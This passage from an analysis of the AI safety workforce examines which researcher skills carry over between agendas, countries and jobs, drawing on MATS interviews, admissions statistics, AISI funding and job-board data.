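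Money has probably made more difference. AISI has £66 million a year, about $88 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. In October 2026 the British government planned a further £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A budget that size lets an institute keep a few people on disputed risks while most of its staff work on ministers' current concerns.

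### Expertise that stops at the border

Methods for testing AI systems carry over well between countries. A test that shows whether a model can break into a network, for example, works equally well in Britain and Australia. After AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary told Reuters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Leung had already visited Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the year after that visit.

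Access to the models does not carry over so easily. In April AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos. By September it wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to a later version, Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October a minister said AISI was testing the latest models again. For a time, its staff couldn't fully use their skills on the models that mattered most, though those skills had not declined.

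Security rules can also limit the work people do after moving abroad. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that slow and restrictive clearance can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. An American who has spent ten years testing models for biological risks might be less useful to a British security official than a weaker scientist with clearance.

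Legal knowledge is probably the most local of all. As the European Union and some American states introduce their own rules for AI, developers and regulators will need people to test models and people to judge whether companies have complied. These jobs depend on local knowledge to very different degrees. Suppose someone who moves from Brussels to California keeps all their skill at testing, 40% of their legal knowledge and none of their contacts. The table gives invented weights for three jobs, and the last row shows how much of their productivity someone in each job would keep.

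| | Evaluator | Auditor | Policy adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI systems | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Local law | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local contacts and reputation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Transfer** | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

On these numbers, the policy adviser loses more by changing country than the theorist in the earlier example did by moving to empirical work. The adviser's losses could be smaller than this, since someone who has seen one law fail will recognise the same mistake in another draft. Still, a funder can't assume that all 500 governance FTEs could move to wherever the next important law appears. The European AI Office alone has 50 of them, and much of their knowledge is about applying European law.

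Governments could make this expertise easier to transfer by agreeing on common standards. If two sets of rules were similar enough that people kept 80% of their legal knowledge, the auditor's transfer would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 and the adviser's from 0.30 to 0.50, though the adviser would still have no contacts in the California legislature.

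## What employers and hiring data say about which skills carry over

Researchers can change agenda only if somebody will hire or fund them to do the new work. Employers also see things that headcounts don't show, such as what applicants from other fields can't yet do. The training programme MATS interviewed 31 people in early 2024 and 23 in late 2025, including research leaders and funders. It mainly wanted to know whom to train, so both studies describe the skills employers look for, and neither compares researchers who changed agenda with newcomers.

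### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, written by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues after the 2024 interviews, sorts researchers into three types. Connectors have original ideas about what would make AI safe, link theory to experiments and often start new agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing agenda and are good at choosing the next one. Amplifiers understand the research but are most useful as managers, organisers and communicators. Few people belong entirely to one type, and the differences tend to fade with experience. Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, who both moved from theory to experiments, count as Connectors.

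Safety organisations often hire Amplifiers who have had little contact with the field. Iterators have nearly always proved themselves elsewhere first, but may need six months or more of extra training. Hiring Connectors from outside the field is almost impossible, according to yams and colleagues, because the best preparation for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it.

This evidence covers moves into the field, and moves between agendas could differ. Skill at reasoning about safety is hard to bring in from outside the field, but it is useful in many safety agendas. A Connector who changes agenda might therefore have an advantage over newcomers that an Iterator wouldn't have.

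In 2024, the safety teams at AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and mostly wanted experienced Iterators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also mostly wanted them, as these organisations had usually formed around one Connector's idea and didn't need another Connector. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few established directions. Universities valued Connectors more than the other employers did, because academics study many approaches to AI and want work that links today's models to the older literature.

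One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Existing employers mostly hire for existing agendas, so their answers leave out much of the demand for people who could start the next one. This is a serious problem for a funder who expects priorities to change. yams and colleagues deliberately wrote little about founding organisations. They also saw few opportunities for theorists whose work was far from current AI methods, but two years later Resolution was hiring an agent foundations team.

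A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for AI companies, saying that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire and that its recent work would have been impossible without research engineers. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. An employer can therefore need a manager most urgently and still need more Iterators in total, so a ranking of "demand" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it measures urgency or number of hires.

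### How demand had changed by late 2025

Employers still strongly preferred Iterators in the second study, but MATS now saw a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others as a major limit on growth. The 2024 study had found this shortage mainly at medium-sized organisations. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so even organisations with money to spend were turning away promising juniors in favour of people who could work independently from the start.

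When mentors are scarce, a convert can be a better hire than a more productive newcomer. Suppose a newcomer produces seven units of output a year and a convert produces six. If supervising the newcomer reduces a senior colleague's output by two units, and the convert needs no supervision, the newcomer adds only five units overall, one fewer than the convert. But experience doesn't always make someone independent in a new agenda. A theorist who can't yet recognise a bad experiment may need as much supervision as a graduate.

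Most of the technical organisations in the second study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work. Employers also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. They had noticed that senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could tell when generated code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later. This fits the trials of AI assistance, in which people produced more with help but didn't learn more.

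In January 2026, the host of Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* also reported that demand was starting to move away from Iterators. His source was Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, who had helped direct both studies, so this is not independent confirmation.

A reader of the second study asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, since people who had prepared for Connector and Amplifier jobs would suffer if those jobs never appeared. The study's author replied that MATS had made no formal assessment. He thought the three types were still useful and that AI companies still wanted Iterators but increasingly looked for people who also had a Connector's judgement. He called the predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested checking again in two years.

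In the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues found that predictions of future needs didn't consistently agree, so there was no common forecast to confirm. The newer forecast has some support from the trial in which AI agents could do the engineering but lacked research taste. Even so, Connectors could become more valuable without many jobs opening up for them, especially if each organisation needs only one or two.

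The apparent change between 2024 and 2025 might also be because MATS talked to different people each year. Neither study gives a count of answers to each question, and the second included more on governance. MATS describes its results as a synthesis of impressions. It also trains researchers and asked for donations at the end of both reports, so the findings that go against its interests are more persuasive. Employers told MATS that three months, the length of many fellowships, was often too short to identify independent researchers, and that they would need fewer of the junior staff such programmes produce.

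### The skills employers found missing

Employers in the second study considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. According to the first study, Iterators develop it by running many experiments and following the field's debates, while Connectors need long arguments with other researchers. Someone who learned to recognise promising theorems would have had little of the feedback that teaches people to recognise promising experiments. General habits, such as dropping a project that isn't working, might carry over better.

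Taste is also hard to judge separately from agreement with a researcher's ideas. Even a well-known Connector with good judgement might be a poor fit for an organisation if its leaders don't share their ideas. Interviewees at growing organisations said that people with strong research vision were often less willing to compromise. A Connector who joins somebody else's agenda may have to give up much of the independence that made them productive.

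MATS has tried to test research taste directly by asking applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers about 394 applicants who took the test. When MATS reviewed its admissions in May 2026, mentors had not yet rated the fellows from that round, so nobody could tell whether the test identifies better researchers. Giving a similar test to researchers before and after they change agendas would be more useful for measuring transfer.

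Working in large production codebases is another common difficulty. AI companies separate research (testing safety ideas) from implementation (building them into products). Implementers have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS found that people can't learn this work outside the leading companies, which fill most of these jobs from their existing engineering staff.

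The job requires both kinds of training in Becker's theory, general and firm-specific. Software engineers can gain the general skills at any large company, but only insiders know how a particular company's systems fit together. That helps explain how Anthropic could move so many product engineers to security work at once. An outside researcher who understood the safety problem better could still take months to make a change that those engineers could make in days.

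In governance, the main gap was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch or how officials made policy. They could learn some of this by reading, but employers thought political timing and dealing with bureaucracy required practice. Successful candidates also built relationships with people who disagreed with them and accepted partial wins. Researchers used to settling arguments by proof might find this frustrating.

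The 2024 study left out governance organisations because it had too little data on them, and the second study interviewed only a few. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that technical researchers lack experience of government. There is almost no evidence on whether someone with that experience could move easily from, say, disclosure rules to export controls.

### What research mentors choose

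MATS's admissions data give a better idea of how much particular skills matter in different agendas. MATS scores applicants on research, engineering and personal skills, and mentors then rank the people they would like to supervise. MATS notes that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies, and that fellows don't need machine learning experience. But MATS reports that only about 4–7% of applicants get in, and a record relevant to the mentor's research helps.

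When MATS scores applicants for experimental research, it estimates how well their experience will transfer. It multiplies an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience is directly relevant to the work they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. Research makes up half of the total score, so an applicant with equal marks for everything would lose 20% of their total for distant experience. The multipliers are a judgement by people who select researchers, and MATS hasn't tested whether they match the productivity that people lose.

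MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares mentors' choices in three kinds of experimental research. For each skill, the table gives the factor by which the odds of a mentor ranking an applicant changed with a one-standard-deviation higher score on that skill, if the applicant's other scores stayed the same.

| | Interpretability | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Control and oversight |
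|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant research skill | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Personal skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Mathematics more than tripled the odds in interpretability but made little difference in the other two agendas. A mathematician moving to experimental work should therefore have much better odds in some agendas than in others. Machine learning engineering raised the odds by about the same amount in all three, as we would expect of a general skill.

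The estimates are rough because each comes from about 330 applicants, of whom mentors ranked only a few dozen, and because language models assigned the skill scores. Mentors may also be wrong about which skills their research needs. Across three earlier rounds, MATS (2026) found that a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Before that, yams and colleagues had recommended comparing completion times on the same test to find the stronger of two Iterators.

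The test might still measure something important, because most people with very low scores never became fellows, so the ratings can't show how well they would have done. But the result is a reason not to assume that the skills employers select for are the ones that make someone good at the work.

### Why employers rely on people they know

If scores are unreliable and there is little time for supervision, a bad hire is a serious problem. Employers in the second study therefore relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone whose standards they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

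An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose one applicant in ten can work independently. A trusted colleague recommends 80% of those who can and 10% of those who can't, so an applicant they recommend has a 47% chance of being independent. An unfamiliar professor recommends 95% of those who can and 85% of those who can't, so their recommendation raises the chance only from 10% to 11%.

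Suppose a theorist has an excellent reference from a colleague whose standards other theorists know well. An employer in empirical research may not know those standards and so give the reference almost no weight. A less able applicant with a familiar referee may then get the job. Reputation can therefore be specific to one research agenda even when the skill behind it is general.

According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. Some of the gap arises because many of the rest listed no referee. Among those who did list one, mentors ranked 8.9%. People who know someone at a safety organisation may also have more relevant experience, so the reference itself may not explain all of the remaining gap.

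In an earlier round, mentors rated fellows with a referee of this kind slightly higher, at 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31 for others. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the type of referee added nothing to a prediction based on application reviewers' scores. A familiar referee seems to help people get in more than it helps predict who will do well. But the comparison covers only 86 fellows, and its familiar referees include those from any AI safety organisation. It doesn't test whether a theorist's referee is less useful in empirical research, which is plausible but inferred from the interviews.

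Employers suggested two remedies. One was a standard evaluation in which a mentor rates a fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help most if mentors in different agendas used the same scale. The other was a four-week work trial, which would let employers see four to five times as many people as a longer programme but would produce less research. A funder could pay for such trials for researchers whose agenda has lost support. Four weeks may be too short to judge independence, but a trial would at least give these researchers a referee in the new agenda.

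### What job advertisements add

The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 advertisements for AI safety and security jobs between March 2023 and March 2026. Each was labelled with the most important skills for the job, and many had more than one label. Research was the most common, at 43%, followed by policy at 24% and software engineering at 21%. The table shows how demand for research and policy skills varied.

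| Jobs advertised | Number | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 30% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% |
| Leadership jobs at any employer | 349 | 9% | 34% |

Research skill is useful to every type of employer, so in Lazear's terms researchers have a fairly thick labour market. Nearly half of the policy jobs also listed research skill. But the research label covers both training a neural network and analysing a law, so the overlap may mostly reflect policy research, which wouldn't make it easier for an interpretability researcher to move.

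Information security was the most common requirement at AI companies, appearing in 49% of their job advertisements. Security engineers therefore have a way into AI safety that doesn't depend on a particular theory of alignment. Software engineers who want to work in government have far fewer choices. The UK's AI Security Institute posted more than half of the public-sector jobs and asked for software engineering in a third of its advertisements, compared with 12% at other public institutions.

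Only 9% of leadership jobs had a research label, compared with 52% for management. Leaders may still need to understand research, because the labels covered only the main skills. The data also exclude the many senior jobs that organisations fill without advertising, and those of Connectors who lead institutes they founded. Advertisements are better evidence of what employers want than a handful of interviews, but they don't show who got the job or how well that person did.

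### Managers and other generalists

Amplifiers include generalists, the field's term for people who run projects, organisations and training programmes. In 2026, senior staff at several organisations discussed hiring generalists in seven interviews and one written response. Several thought that an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that good judgement about running an organisation takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and that person quickly became very effective.

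Researchers who became managers had a harder time. Some took the job out of duty and had to learn to manage people while doing it. At one organisation, people with research habits but no operations experience made decisions that others had to correct. If experienced outsiders can catch up in weeks, a researcher who moves into operations will often do no better than these newcomers, despite knowing much more about AI safety.

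Interviewees disagreed about whether a good project manager could manage research without a research background. Anthropic's interpretability team wanted managers who had worked in research or engineering. Others in the field think newcomers need months to learn the field's priorities, especially in small organisations where a programme manager makes strategic decisions every week. These jobs could suit a researcher who is good with people.

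The interviews were few and mostly with governance and field-building organisations, and the interviewers were themselves trying to enter the field in such jobs. One established organisation reported no difficulty hiring and had filled its last vacancy through a referral. The evidence that management skill carries over is therefore only suggestive, though it is consistent with the 2024 study and with the careers of people like Malo Bourgon.

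Organisations can also lose capacity when their managers leave. One person described having to track down former staff of a six-year-old organisation because it had no record of how it had made its decisions. An institution that changes its agenda by replacing its people, as MIRI did, keeps its procedures only if someone has written them down.

### What MATS alumni did next

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The results cover employers, publications and funding, but not whether respondents changed research agendas. About 95% of the 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onwards worked at an AI safety organisation. The share is probably lower among all alumni, since people with successful careers are more likely to reply. MATS reports a figure of about 80% for everyone who took part before 2025. The survey also lists about four-fifths of the 106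 as working at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe, so its categories may be unreliable.

According to MATS, 32 alumni said the programme helped them by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. People could give several reasons, and 75 of the 126 they gave were about a CV, connections or a reference. A retraining programme for researchers who change agenda would probably have to help with all three as well as teach the new methods.

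### How well each capacity carries over

These sources contain much more information about what employers want than about what researchers lose when they move. The last column rates the evidence on moves between safety agendas, and none of the ratings is strong.

| Capacity | What these sources suggest about transfer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very useful in interpretability, much less so in control or in testing for dangerous capabilities | Weak: mentors' choices in one admissions round |
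| Engineering | General skill carries over widely, but knowledge of one company's code does not | Moderate: interviews, advertisements and admissions data largely agree |
| Experimental method | Probably carries over well between empirical agendas, but people from outside may need six months or more of training | Weak: mostly employers' impressions |
| Research taste | General habits may carry over, but judgement about which questions are promising may have to be relearned | Very weak: no measurements before and after a move |
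| Management | Carries over well, with disagreement about managing research | Moderate for operations, weak for research management |
| Policy knowledge | Hard to acquire without working in or with government, and little is known about moves between policy areas | Weak: few governance interviews |
| Reputation | Loses value where employers don't know the referee, even if the person's skills still apply | Moderate for entering the field, weak for moves within it |
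| Infrastructure | Company systems are of little use elsewhere, and unwritten procedures leave with the staff | Very weak: a few interviews |
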